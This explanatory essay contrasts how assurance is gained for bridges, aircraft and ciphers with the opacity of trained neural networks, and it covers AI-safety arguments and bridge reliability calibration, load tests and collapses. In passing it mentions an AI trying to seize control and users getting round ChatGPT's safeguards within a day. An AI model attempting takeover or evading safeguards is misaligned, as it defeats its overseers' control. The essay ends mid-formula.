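# Where the assurance behind bridges, aircraft and ciphers comes from

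## The contrast between engineered systems and trained neural networks

People trust their lives, money and secrets to bridges, aircraft and ciphers (methods of scrambling a message so that only someone with the key can read it). Engineers design these systems before anyone builds them, and can usually give a reason for each part. Neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image generators, get their inner workings from a training procedure, and their makers find out what they can do largely by trying them. Many writers on AI safety think this difference matters a great deal. In their view, bridges come with a guarantee that neural networks lack, and people who would refuse to drive over an unanalysed bridge should be at least as wary of an unanalysed AI.

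Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, whatever the confidence rests on. A guarantee is narrower, a claim that a stated failure cannot happen, or has at most a stated probability, given stated assumptions. A village can have excellent assurance about its old stone bridge without having a guarantee, and a guarantee gives very little assurance if its assumptions are false.

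### How a neural network is made

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers that represent the input, say a sentence or a photograph, pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function (a common one, max(x, 0), just turns negative sums into zero). A large model has billions of weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. The training program then feeds in an example, computes a number called the loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers it:

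w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times. A language model first learns this way to predict the next fragment of text. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

People write the training program, choose the network's layout and gather the data, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network applies, and finding them afterwards takes research. In late 2024, language models often gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Transluce, an independent research lab, looked at which internal values ran highest when a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, made this mistake, and used another AI to summarise what kinds of text had raised those values before. Some of the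 strongest were associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses, and in a calendar or a Bible 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those values, the model answered correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe this case in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program written by hand.

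The training data do not determine what the network will do on other inputs, either. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and can then give different answers on new inputs. For example, one network might recognise cows by the animal and another by the grass underneath, and nobody could tell them apart until they were shown a cow on a beach. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry, in that developers control the ingredients and conditions and can predict the final loss, but unlike chemical engineers, developers do not know the exact properties of the product in advance. Even perfect data might not be enough, because a theorem in the mathematical theory they use shows that learning can favour a simple rule that fits the data slightly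 worse over a complicated rule that fits better, as long as the amount of data is limited. This theorem covers an idealised form of learning, and the evidence that ordinary training behaves similarly comes from experiments on small models, so the result is best read as a warning about what could happen.

### Who draws the contrast, and in what words

People usually describe trained neural networks as "grown". In an essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the process to raising a plant or a bacterial colony. Developers set the conditions, but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Amodei also calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", as AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma*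 (2025) reported. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the process to growing tomatoes, where you can plant the seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the plant works.

Soares had made a sharper version of the point earlier, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He wrote that the field once tried to build a theory of cognition, failed, and moved on. Modern AI engineering, he says, is about building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, "not about comprehending minds". He exempts researchers who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, but thinks the prospects for controlling AIs smarter than people are dim without a real science of artificial minds. He adds that even a very good theory can fail outside the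 conditions in which it was tested. Newton's mechanics made superb predictions for centuries, but someone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss.

One reader disputed this history in the discussion of *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. The reader thought the opening sounded like a complaint that aerodynamics stopped being a science once people started building planes. A defender of Soares replied that nobody understands language models as well as the Wright brothers understood flight, and that machine learning today is closer to ancient cookery and medicine than to modern chemistry. The Wrights don't quite fit either argument. In 1901, after losing confidence in the published data on wings, they built a wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred shapes, so much of the understanding the defender credits them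 with came from trial.

The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted", and their favourite example of a crafted system is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. They write on the book's website that its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* uses aircraft to draw the same contrast. In its account, early AI researchers hoped to find the principles of intelligence much as aeronautical engineers study which shapes make good wings, but a messier approach overtook them when progress stalled.

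In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) start from the same worry. They argue that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices go through exceptionally rigorous safety certification, and that AI systems of comparable danger should meet standards at least as strict. Tests alone, they say, cannot supply the evidence. They propose combining a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states precisely what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification and issues a certificate that others can audit. The result may be a formal proof, a sound upper limit on the probability of harm or, where neither is available, an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. Their "guarantee" is therefore broader than proof. They use certification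 mainly as a benchmark of strictness, so their comparison does not depend on whether an airliner's certificate amounts to a guarantee even in this broad sense.

A 2024 report on nuclear command systems from the Institute for Security and Technology recommends keeping "unassurable technologies like AI" out of the most critical systems. It also recommends minimizing software wherever hardware that is easier to assure can do the job. On that reading, assurance is doubtful for much ordinary, handwritten code as well as for neural networks.

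### The no-retries argument

The contrast would matter less if people could build an AI, watch it go wrong and build a better one. According to the no-retries argument, if the first serious failure of a very capable AI cannot be undone, its safety must be established before deployment. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) calls this the problem of the "first critical try". A critical try is one that is likely to prevent any further attempt, for instance because the AI went wrong and killed the people who would have made it. Yudkowsky thought people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they lack a textbook from the future listing the simple solutions that turn out to work. For example, most neural networks for decades used a complicated and fragile function inside each unit. Researchers discovered and adopted max(x, 0), which is far simpler and works much better,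 only much later. He fears that on a critical try everyone will still be using the equivalent of the fragile function.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) opens with the Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years, where no technician could reach it. The fullest example in the literature around the book is a submersible. OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre vessel, Titan, and answered critics of the hull by pointing to its sensors, which were supposed to warn of damage. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, told senior management that repeated cycles of pressure could damage the hull and that it could then fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. On 15 July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors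 recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. Titan made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that a warning is useful only to people with a theory good enough to interpret it. Engineering usually matures by trial and error, they write, and early submarines often flooded, crashed or exploded before modern ones became dependable. After the Titan submersible was lost, experts could at least examine the wreckage and say what had happened. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would get that chance with a superintelligence, and that the experts would not know how to interpret the remains anyway. Titan was designed from end to end, so its example supports the claim about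 retries far better than the claim about design.

Put together, the contrast and the claim about retries give an argument in five steps:

1. Engineers design bridges, aircraft and ciphers from principles that they understand.
2. That understanding lets them guarantee such a system before anyone uses it.
3. Nobody designs a trained neural network from understood principles in this way.
4. A problem that allows no retries needs a system that comes with a guarantee beforehand.
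5. Therefore trained neural networks are unfit for problems that allow no retries.

This argument is a reconstruction from several people's claims, and not all of them would accept it. The claim that nobody designs these networks and the claim about retries come from Soares and Yudkowsky. The demand for a guarantee is closer to the position of Skalse and colleagues. Judging by a passage that a commenter quotes under *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky denies that mathematics could prove an AI safe even in principle. Another commenter reads him as wanting theory to provide enough insight to make the first try go well.

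The argument also has a logical gap. Steps 1 and 2 say that understanding a design is enough for a guarantee, but the conclusion requires that it be the only way to get one. Skalse and colleagues reject that stronger claim. In their scheme, if the verifier can show that the AI's outputs meet the specification, the guarantee holds however the AI was produced, even if the network stays opaque. A network that nobody understands could propose bridge designs, provided that a trusted program checked each one against the loads. How far this works beyond cases like bridge design depends on whether anyone can write down the specification and the world model. For systems that deal with people or whole economies, Skalse and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could build the model by hand.

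The retries premise also has critics. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, complained that Yudkowsky slides between the claim that the first critical try has to succeed and the claim that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing about how to align an AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stressed that developers can still learn from failures that do not end the world, such as catching an AI that tries and fails to seize control. Defenders in the discussion of *Irretrievability* answered that nobody denies this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. That seems to describe the disagreement correctly, which makes it a dispute about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to a stronger one. Neither the Mars lander analogy nor the submarine analogy gives a figure for that.

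### Five grounds for confidence

The rest of the argument assumes that confidence in an engineered object comes from theory, which is open to doubt. People may trust bridges, aircraft and ciphers mainly for reasons other than proof. The structure may have strength to spare, it may have held when tested under load, its designers may have fixed the faults that made earlier versions fail, or clever people may have spent years trying to break it without success. If so, trained networks may still lack something that bridges have, but it would not be confidence derived from theory. It helps to distinguish five grounds for confidence.

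- Proof shows that a property holds in every case that the assumptions cover. A programmer can prove, for instance, that a sorting program returns its numbers in ascending order whatever list it receives.
- Calculation works out how a system should behave from a model of its parts. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times, and their misses are independent, both miss it once in a million. All the weight is on "independent", because fog can blind two cameras at once.
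- Test means trying the thing and seeing. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles on similar roads. "Probably" is doing some work there: a car that failed exactly once per million miles on average would still complete such a run about 37% of the time, and it takes about three million clean miles to push that figure down to 5%.
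- Track record is what happened to a design in real use, failures included. Skalse and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, against a later failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They credit deeper theory for the improvement, though the collapses themselves must have taught the theorists something.
- Surviving attack is the record of able people trying to break a system and failing, as with a cipher whose full design has been public for decades. The quality and length of the attack matter a great deal. Evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail for months before its release, Skalse and colleagues note, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day.

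## Safety margins and design codes for bridges

Of the five grounds for confidence, calculation comes closest to what people mean when they say a bridge is guaranteed to be safe. Before construction, engineers calculate whether each girder (one of the long beams that hold up the deck) will be strong enough. They cannot know exactly how heavy the traffic or how strong the finished girder will be, so they leave a margin.

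The traditional margin is a safety factor, the required ratio of a structure's calculated strength to the load expected on it. With a safety factor of 2, a beam that will carry 100 tonnes has to be strong enough for 200. The margin is usually set by a design code, a published set of rules that fixes the loads, strengths and margins a design must satisfy. The main American code for bridges comes from AASHTO, the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials. Before 1970, the code's only method was to keep the stress in every part below an allowed level, according to *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), a guide by Caltrans, California's transport department. A method with separate factors for separate loads arrived in the early 1970s. The present method, load and resistance factor design, bases the size of those factors on statistics.

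### Sizing a girder

Under the present AASHTO code, a designer scales the expected loads up, scales the calculated strength down, and checks that the second figure is still at least as large as the first:

γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + … ≤ φR

Each Q is the effect of one kind of load on the member, such as the bending that the deck's weight causes in a girder. Each γ is a load factor. R is the member's calculated strength, and φ is a resistance factor of 1 or somewhat less. The full version has one more multiplier, usually close to 1, that accounts for the bridge's importance and its ability to survive the loss of a part.

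Loads that are harder to predict have larger factors. In the main strength check, the factor is 1.25 for the weight of the structure, 1.5 for the asphalt and 1.75 for traffic. Asphalt has a larger factor than concrete because its thickness varies a lot. Measurements on bridges in Ontario averaged 3.5 inches, with a typical spread of about a quarter of that. The strength factor φ is 1.00 for steel girders in bending and 0.90 for reinforced concrete girders in bending.

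Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues (2007), in *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code*, give the figures for an outer steel girder of a bridge on US-59 in Oklahoma. The structure's weight contributes 8,496 units of bending, the asphalt 1,493 and the traffic 7,120. The left side of the inequality is therefore

1.25 × 8,496 + 1.5 × 1,493 + 1.75 × 7,120 ≈ 25,320

The girder's calculated strength is 26,585, about 5% more than required, so it passes. The plain sum of the loads is 17,109, which in older terms gives a safety factor of about 1.55.

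One such check is not enough, because a bridge can fail in several ways. Each defined way of failing is called a limit state, and *Limit States* (2022), a handbook chapter from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), sorts them into four groups. Strength limit states concern the heaviest load the bridge is likely to meet in 75 years. Service limit states concern everyday traffic, which should not leave a girder permanently bent or make bolted joints slip. Fatigue and fracture limit states concern cracks that grow as trucks pass over millions of times, and extreme-event limit states concern rare shocks such as earthquakes. The designer checks the inequality for every limit state that applies, with different factors. For steel bridges, the traffic factor is 1.75 in the main strength check and 1.30 in the check against permanent bending.

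A girder that reaches a strength limit state does not necessarily collapse. AISC describes extensive distress and damage at that point, though in theory the structure still holds together. In the rest of this section, "failure" therefore means that the load on a member exceeds its strength, which is less severe than the bridge collapsing.

### The reliability index

Nothing in mechanics makes 1.75 the right factor for traffic. The people who wrote the code chose it to produce a certain value of a quantity called the reliability index, written β. It is the gap between average strength and average load, measured in standard deviations of the difference. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of individual values from their average.)

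Suppose the load on a member averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and its strength averages 200, with a standard deviation of 25. The member fails if the load turns out larger than the strength. On average there are 100 units to spare, and if load and strength vary independently, the standard deviation of the spare amount is √(15² + 25²), or about 29.2. So

β = (200 − 100) / √(15² + 25²) ≈ 3.43

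Failure would take a shortfall of 3.43 standard deviations from the average. If both quantities follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), that happens about 3 times in 10,000.

If the members come from a less consistent factory, the standard deviation of strength might be 35 while the average stays at 200. Average strength is still twice average load, so both batches have the same safety factor. But β falls to 100/√(15² + 35²), or about 2.6, and the failure probability rises to roughly 43 in 10,000, about 14 times the earlier figure. The main argument for using the reliability index instead of a single safety factor is that the same margin provides more safety when engineers know the load and the strength more precisely, and a fixed ratio ignores this.

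### The targets

For the strength checks in the ninth edition of the AASHTO code (2020), AISC gives a general target reliability index of β = 3.5, which AASHTO (2010) equated with a failure probability of 2 in 10,000. The Federal Highway Administration announced approval of the tenth edition (2024) in the memorandum *Approval of the Use of Structural Design Standards* (Burrows, 2026). That edition still uses load and resistance factors, but *AASHTO Issues 10th LRFD Bridge Design Spec Edition*, in AASHTO Journal, mentions extensive changes to the section on loads.

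In Europe the corresponding rules are the Eurocodes. The general one, EN 1990, recommends minimum values of β that depend on how bad a failure would be. The table shows its first-generation values. A second generation came out in 2023, but in the United Kingdom the first remains the applicable standard until 30 March 2028 unless an authority or a project specifies otherwise, according to BSI's *Eurocode 5*.

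| Code and class | Period | Target β | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASHTO, strength | 75 years | 3.5 | about 2 in 10,000 |
| Eurocode, low consequences | 50 years | 3.3 | about 5 in 10,000 |
| Eurocode, medium consequences | 50 years | 3.8 | about 7 in 100,000 |
| Eurocode, high consequences | 50 years | 4.3 | about 9 in 1,000,000 |

The period matters because a bridge is more likely to meet an exceptionally heavy load in 50 years than in one. For a single year, the three Eurocode values are 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2. Targets are lower where the stakes are lower. Aspire, a magazine on concrete bridges, reports a target of only 1.0 for one service check that engineers use when rating existing concrete box-girder bridges of a certain type.

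Each β in the table depends on its own assumptions about trucks, steel and concrete, so a girder with a β of 3.8 under one set of assumptions may be weaker than one with 3.5 under another. The table therefore does not show that a typical European bridge is safer than an American one.

### How past practice entered the formula

In principle, a code committee could choose its target by weighing the cost of stronger bridges against the harm from failures. Andrzej Nowak, the engineer who led the calibration of the AASHTO code (fitting its factors to a target), thinks this is rarely practical because the data are so hard to get. In *Target Reliability for New, Existing and Historical Structures*, Nowak and Kaszyńska recommend that engineers instead calculate β for structures built to the existing code. If that class of structure has no reported problems, they conclude that the existing code is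 adequate, and perhaps more cautious than necessary. The lowest β they found can then serve as the target for the new code. *Reliability Calibration of Bridge Design Code* derived a target from existing AASHTO designs this way in 1986.

The American project began that same year. European engineers had started earlier, and Ontario had published its own code of this kind in 1979 (Kulicki, 2011, *The U.S. Experience with Developing and Implementing a Probability Based Limit States*). Nowak's team asked state transport departments for plans, chose about 200 representative bridges from 107 sets, and calculated the loads and strengths of each under the 1989 AASHTO rules.

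The old rules gave very uneven results. In Nowak and Kaszyńska's tables, a steel girder 9 metres long and 1.2 metres from its neighbours has a β of 2.00 in bending, while one 18 metres long and 2.4 metres from its neighbours has a β of 3.96. Both designs obeyed the same code, but the calculated failure probability of the first is about 600 times that of the second. Girders between these extremes came close to the eventual target. At a length of 18 metres and a spacing of 1.8 metres, β was 3.54 for steel, 3.42 for reinforced concrete and 3.62 for prestressed concrete.

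To reach the target β of 3.5, the calibrators guessed a set of load and resistance factors, calculated β for girders that would just satisfy them, and changed the factors until the results came close to 3.5. Kulicki and colleagues point out that many different sets of factors would meet the same target. They list β values between 3.46 and 4.03 for girders designed to the 2004 edition, a far narrower range than before. The reform therefore evened out safety between short and long bridges, and between narrow and wide girder spacings, more than it changed its overall level.

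This reasoning is circular, but that has advantages. If the calculation overestimates the weight of trucks, it does so for both old and new bridges, so much of the error cancels when engineers compare the two. Matching the old β also draws on evidence from outside the calculation, because thousands of bridges with roughly this much spare strength stood up well enough for engineers to keep building them.

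The argument covers only structures that resemble the old ones. The calibration dealt with girder and slab bridges, and the truck calculations covered spans of 10 to 200 feet. A bridge of a new kind or in a new material has no satisfactory past to match, so only the calculation supports its β of 3.5. If the old bridges were needlessly strong, or shared a weakness that had not yet appeared, the new code carries that over too. Step 2 of the argument reconstructed earlier attributes the guarantee to engineers' understanding, but for ordinary bridges it also comes partly from their track record, which entered the code as a number.

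Cost also affects the targets. Nowak and Kaszyńska recommend a β of 3.5 to 4.0 for a new structure of medium importance, but only 2.5 to 3.0 for an existing one, mainly because strengthening a finished bridge is expensive. Inspections and a shorter period between checks also justify part of the difference. Lowering β from 3.5 to 2.5 multiplies the calculated failure probability by about 27.

### Why the probability is notional

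Engineers who calibrate codes treat the figure of 2 failures in 10,000 girders as a notional probability, which they calculate from a design model and use to compare designs, not to forecast how often real structures fail. As a forecast, a β of 2.00 for the old short girder would mean that about one such girder in 44 fails during its design life, and engineers would hardly have called that class of bridge satisfactory.

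Part of the trouble is that the result depends on the assumed shape of the curves. Kulicki and colleagues simulated the US-59 girder 100,000 times with random loads and a random strength, and the load exceeded the strength 26 times, which gives a β of 3.47. They assumed that strength follows a lognormal distribution, which has fewer very weak girders than a bell curve would. Putting the same averages and standard deviations into the simple formula above, which suits bell curves, lowers β to about 3.15 and raises the expected count to around 80.

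The lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice because a girder's strength is roughly the product of several varying quantities, such as its dimensions and the strength of its steel, and such products tend towards a lognormal distribution. But the estimated chance of failure depends on the weakest few girders in 10,000, and nobody has broken enough full-size girders to check whether those few follow the distribution.

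*Reliability*, part of a model code by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, deals with this by convention. It requires engineers to use standardized types of distribution and, if they depart from them in a special case, to test the alternative against representative data. This makes it fair to compare two designs but doesn't make the calculated probability correct.

The figure also applies to a single member. When one girder gives way gradually, the deck can pass its load to the neighbouring girders, so a whole bridge should be considerably safer than its weakest girder (Aspire, 2008). The magazine added that there is plenty of data on how individual members fail but very little on how whole bridges fail.

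Unlike that correction, the factors the formula omits mostly make the bridge less safe than calculated. The largest is gross human error, such as a designer misplacing a decimal point or a builder leaving out half the reinforcing bars. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one member in a thousand in the earlier example (β = 3.43) has half its intended strength because of a blunder. Its average strength is then 100, equal to the average load, so it fails about half the time. Blunders therefore add 5 failures per 10,000 members to the 3 that the formula gives.

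If the designer now raises the average strength to 250 to be safe, the calculated failure probability for a sound member drops to about one in seven million. But a botched member still averages only 125 and fails about one time in ten, so the real probability is about one in 10,000. The extra strength helped, but the formula overstated the benefit by a factor of several hundred.

For variation in the weight of the structure, the calibrators had figures from the Ontario transport ministry, but they used larger ones from a 1980 American report, which Kulicki and colleagues say include some human error. The calibration therefore partly accounts for ordinary sloppiness, but not for a missing row of bolts.

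The formula also leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. It allows for variation around a prediction, but assumes that the engineers have the right kind of prediction. A failure mode that nobody has thought of has no limit state, so no inequality guards against it. *Structural Reliability Assessment*, a set of lecture slides by Trombetti that draws on a standard textbook, separates human factors and modelling uncertainty from physical and statistical uncertainty. Nowak's *Reliability-based Calibration of Bridge Design Codes* lists floods, collisions with ships and vehicles, corrosion, vandalism and explosions among the threats to bridges. The basic sum for a girder includes its weight and the traffic. Designers check for some of the other threats separately, but none of these checks covers an unforeseen load. Counting collapsed bridges would therefore be a poor test of the 2 in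 10,000 figure, since a collapse can have causes that the figure never covered.

### Mechanics and judgement

Much of the calculation is deductive. If a girder rests on supports at its two ends and carries a weight w on every metre of its length L, the laws of statics imply that the greatest bending moment is wL²/8, at the middle. Strength calculations use similar mechanics, along with laboratory tests of steel and concrete. In the data behind the AASHTO code, for example, the stress at which steel in a girder's flanges starts to stretch permanently averaged 5% above the specified value, with a standard deviation of about 10%.

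Designers mostly calculate the loads on each part of a bridge as if the bridge always sprang back to its original shape, and the strength of each part as if its steel could stretch permanently. These assumptions do not strictly agree. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) defends the compromise by arguing that permanent stretching will stay small if the designer uses materials that bend before they break and gives the load more than one path to the ground.

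Estimating truck loads took more guesswork. In the 1980s there were no reliable American data on truck weights, so the calibrators used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario, where the surveyors had tried to pick out heavy ones. They treated these trucks as two weeks of traffic and calculated the bending each would cause on spans of various lengths. Then they extended the resulting curves to 75 years, nearly 2,000 times as long, leaving out the two heaviest trucks as outliers. That may well have been right, but those two trucks were the closest in the data to what the calculation was meant to estimate, the heaviest truck in 75 years.

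Two heavy trucks can also cross side by side. From limited observations, the team assumed that about one truck in 15 has another beside it, and that about one in 450 has a neighbour just like itself. There were almost no data on how closely the weights of neighbouring trucks are correlated, and Kulicki and colleagues call those assumptions "entirely based on judgment". The allowance for errors in the strength formulas also rests on judgment. The task group took the values for this allowance from the 1980 report, and Kulicki and colleagues remark that nobody had challenged them since.

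Later engineers cannot easily check the calibration. For steel and concrete, the calibrators had only averages and spreads, not the underlying test results. The bridge plans were in a University of Michigan office that flooded, and only six sets survive. Nowak and Iatsko (2017) revisited the calibration in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* because its statistics dated from the 1970s and early 1980s, and they proposed new factors.

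Two of the assumptions were instructions to the calibrators to ignore any loss of strength over time, on the understanding that maintenance would preserve the original strength, and to ignore any growth in truck weight. The European standard *EN 1990:2023* (Genorma, 2023) similarly assumes adequate maintenance and use in line with the design assumptions. So even if every other input were right, the 2 in 10,000 figure would apply only to a bridge that never weakens and whose trucks never get heavier. Whether a real bridge stays close to that description depends on the people who inspect it, repair it and enforce its weight limit.

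## Load tests, inspections and collapsed bridges

The strength calculation describes a bridge that matches its drawings and never weakens. To learn about the actual bridge, engineers test it with weights, inspect it and, if it collapses, study the wreckage.

### How a load test works

In a load test, engineers park trucks of known weight on a bridge and measure how it bends. When calculation methods were still poor, engineers used load tests at opening ceremonies to show the public that new bridges were safe. The American Transportation Research Board's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019) mentions bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France that collapsed during such tests. France, Italy and Switzerland still require a test before a new bridge opens. Elsewhere, engineers mostly test unusual designs and old bridges whose strength is in doubt.

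A diagnostic test uses a small fraction of the traffic load in the design code. Engineers use a computer model to predict how the bridge will respond to the test trucks, then compare the prediction with sensor readings. Suppose the model predicts that a girder will sink 10 millimetres and it sinks only 7. If the deck is spreading the trucks' weight over more girders than the engineers assumed, they can correct the model and credit the bridge with more strength. But a bearing that should let the end of the girder slide may have rusted solid and be holding it in place. That added stiffness could disappear under a heavier load, so TRB advises engineers to leave it out of the final calculation.

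For an existing bridge, engineers summarise the result as a rating factor. They take a member's strength, subtract the scaled-up weight of the structure and asphalt, and divide what is left by the scaled-up traffic load. For the Oklahoma girder in the previous section, this gives

(26,585 − 1.25 × 8,496 − 1.5 × 1,493) / (1.75 × 7,120) ≈ 1.10

so the girder has 10% more room for traffic than it needs. If the factor is below 1, the owner may have to post a weight limit. TRB considers a test most useful when the factor is close to 1, because the hidden strength that a test can find may be enough to avoid the limit. A test is unlikely to rescue a bridge with a factor near zero.

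In a proof load test, engineers load the bridge with about as much traffic as the design code prescribes. If it carries this without permanent damage, they accept it for that traffic. They add the weight in steps and agree beforehand on stop criteria, which are sensor readings that end the test because damage is near. A bridge that reaches one of these readings before the full load does not pass. TRB would allow proof tests only in exceptional circumstances on concrete bridges that can break suddenly, since they may do so without useful warning.

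### What a passed test establishes

A passed proof test sets a lower bound on a bridge's strength, because the bridge carried at least that load on that day. This can greatly reduce the calculated probability of failure. The member in the previous section's first example had an average load of 100, an average strength of 200 and a calculated failure probability of about 3 in 10,000. Suppose it now carries a total load of 150 in a test. Only about 2% of such members would have been too weak to carry that load, but they would have accounted for nearly all the failures. For a member that passes, the calculated probability drops to about 5 in a million.

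If corrosion later removes a fifth of the member's strength, however, the lower bound drops from 150 to 120 and the calculated failure probability rises to about 1 in 300, roughly ten times what it was before the test.

Other dangers don't show up in the test. A test bends the bridge a few times, whereas fatigue cracks grow over millions of passing trucks. Parked trucks press down on the foundations, but they don't reproduce scour, in which fast water digs away the riverbed around the foundations, or the sideways force of a ship hitting a pier. TRB also warns that kerbs, barriers and other parts that stiffen a bridge under ordinary traffic may stop helping as the load approaches the bridge's limit. Only loading a bridge until it fails would measure that limit directly, and engineers can do this only with bridges already out of service.

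### Five collapses and the rules that followed

Engineers learned to check for several of these dangers only after a bridge fell.

On 28 December 1879, the middle of the Tay Bridge in Scotland blew down in a gale with a train on it. Everyone on board died, about 75 people by the usual estimate. The designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind. British engineers had no agreed figure for it, although French and American engineers already allowed for strong winds. The inquiry also found bad ironwork and bad maintenance. A government committee then recommended that British railway bridges should withstand a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, and the designers of the Forth Bridge used that figure.

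Nobody had tested steel struts as large as those in the Quebec Bridge. The bridge was to have the longest span in the world, but its designers had lengthened that span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the bridge's weight, so the struts along the bottom carried far more than planned. Engineers on site noticed that some were bending, and one of them travelled to New York to consult Theodore Cooper, the project's consulting engineer. Cooper telegraphed that no more load should go on the bridge, but it collapsed that same afternoon, 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers. No single regulation followed. For the replacement, a new board of engineers made the struts much heavier and tested large models of them first. The new centre span still fell into the river in 1916 while workers were lifting it into place, and 13 more people died.

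The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State would have satisfied a rule like the British one. Its designers had checked that it could resist the steady push of a wind much stronger than the one that destroyed it. But they had made the deck very slender, only 8 feet deep for a main span of 2,800 feet. When a slender deck twists, the air flowing past can push it further in the direction it is already moving. The twisting grows if the deck gains more energy from the wind in each cycle than it loses to friction. On 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, the twisting tore it apart in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Designers of long suspension bridges have since tested models in wind tunnels before building.

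The Silver Bridge carried a road over the Ohio River between West Virginia and Ohio. It hung from chains of steel bars, with only two bars in each link. On 15 December 1967, after 39 years, a crack about a tenth of an inch deep broke one bar, and the whole bridge fell, killing 46 people. In 1968 Congress required national inspection standards, which took effect in 1971 and normally called for an inspection every two years. The inspections were a reasonable response to ageing bridges in general, but they would probably not have saved this one, because the crack was inside a joint and an inspector could not have seen it without taking the joint apart. The safer lesson for designers was to avoid structures that collapse when a single bar breaks.

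Inspectors visited the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis every year, but it collapsed on 1 August 2007 and killed 13 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that some of its gusset plates, the flat plates that join the beams, were about half as thick as they should have been because of a mistake in the original design. Inspectors look for rust, cracks and other changes, but these plates had been too thin since the bridge opened in 1967. The periodic strength calculations covered the beams but usually left out the plates, on the assumption that the plates were designed to be stronger. Over the years the owner added a thicker deck and heavier barriers, and on the day of the collapse a repair crew had piled construction materials over the weak spot. After the collapse, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) told bridge owners to include gusset plates in their calculations.

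Forty years of traffic were a kind of load test, and the I-35W bridge passed it. The margin its designers left for unknowns was large enough to hide their error until other people added weight that used up the rest of it.

### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power on its way out of Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six road workers. Inspectors had found the bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and again in 2023, when they rated its pier protection as in place and functioning properly. They had not missed any decay that caused the collapse, but their inspections did not assess whether a modern ship could knock the bridge down.

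The bridge opened in 1977, when the design code did not mention ship collisions. Its designers nevertheless put crushable fenders around the two main piers and placed four dolphins nearby, which are free-standing structures meant to stop or deflect a stray ship. The Dali missed all four. The pier it hit had passed a sort of accidental proof test many years before, when a containership called Blue Nagoya lost its steering and ran into it. The fender was destroyed but stopped the ship, and the pier suffered only minor damage. The owner rebuilt the fender to the same design. But the Blue Nagoya had about a tenth of the Dali's displacement. The date of the earlier accident is uncertain. The NTSB's final accident report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge*, gives 1977, but the interim report gives 1980.

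American engineers already had a method for this danger, and it too came from a collapse. In May 1980 the cargo ship Summit Venture brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, killing 35 people. Eleven states and the FHWA then paid for research, and in 1991 AASHTO, the association behind the main American bridge code, published a guide with this formula:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

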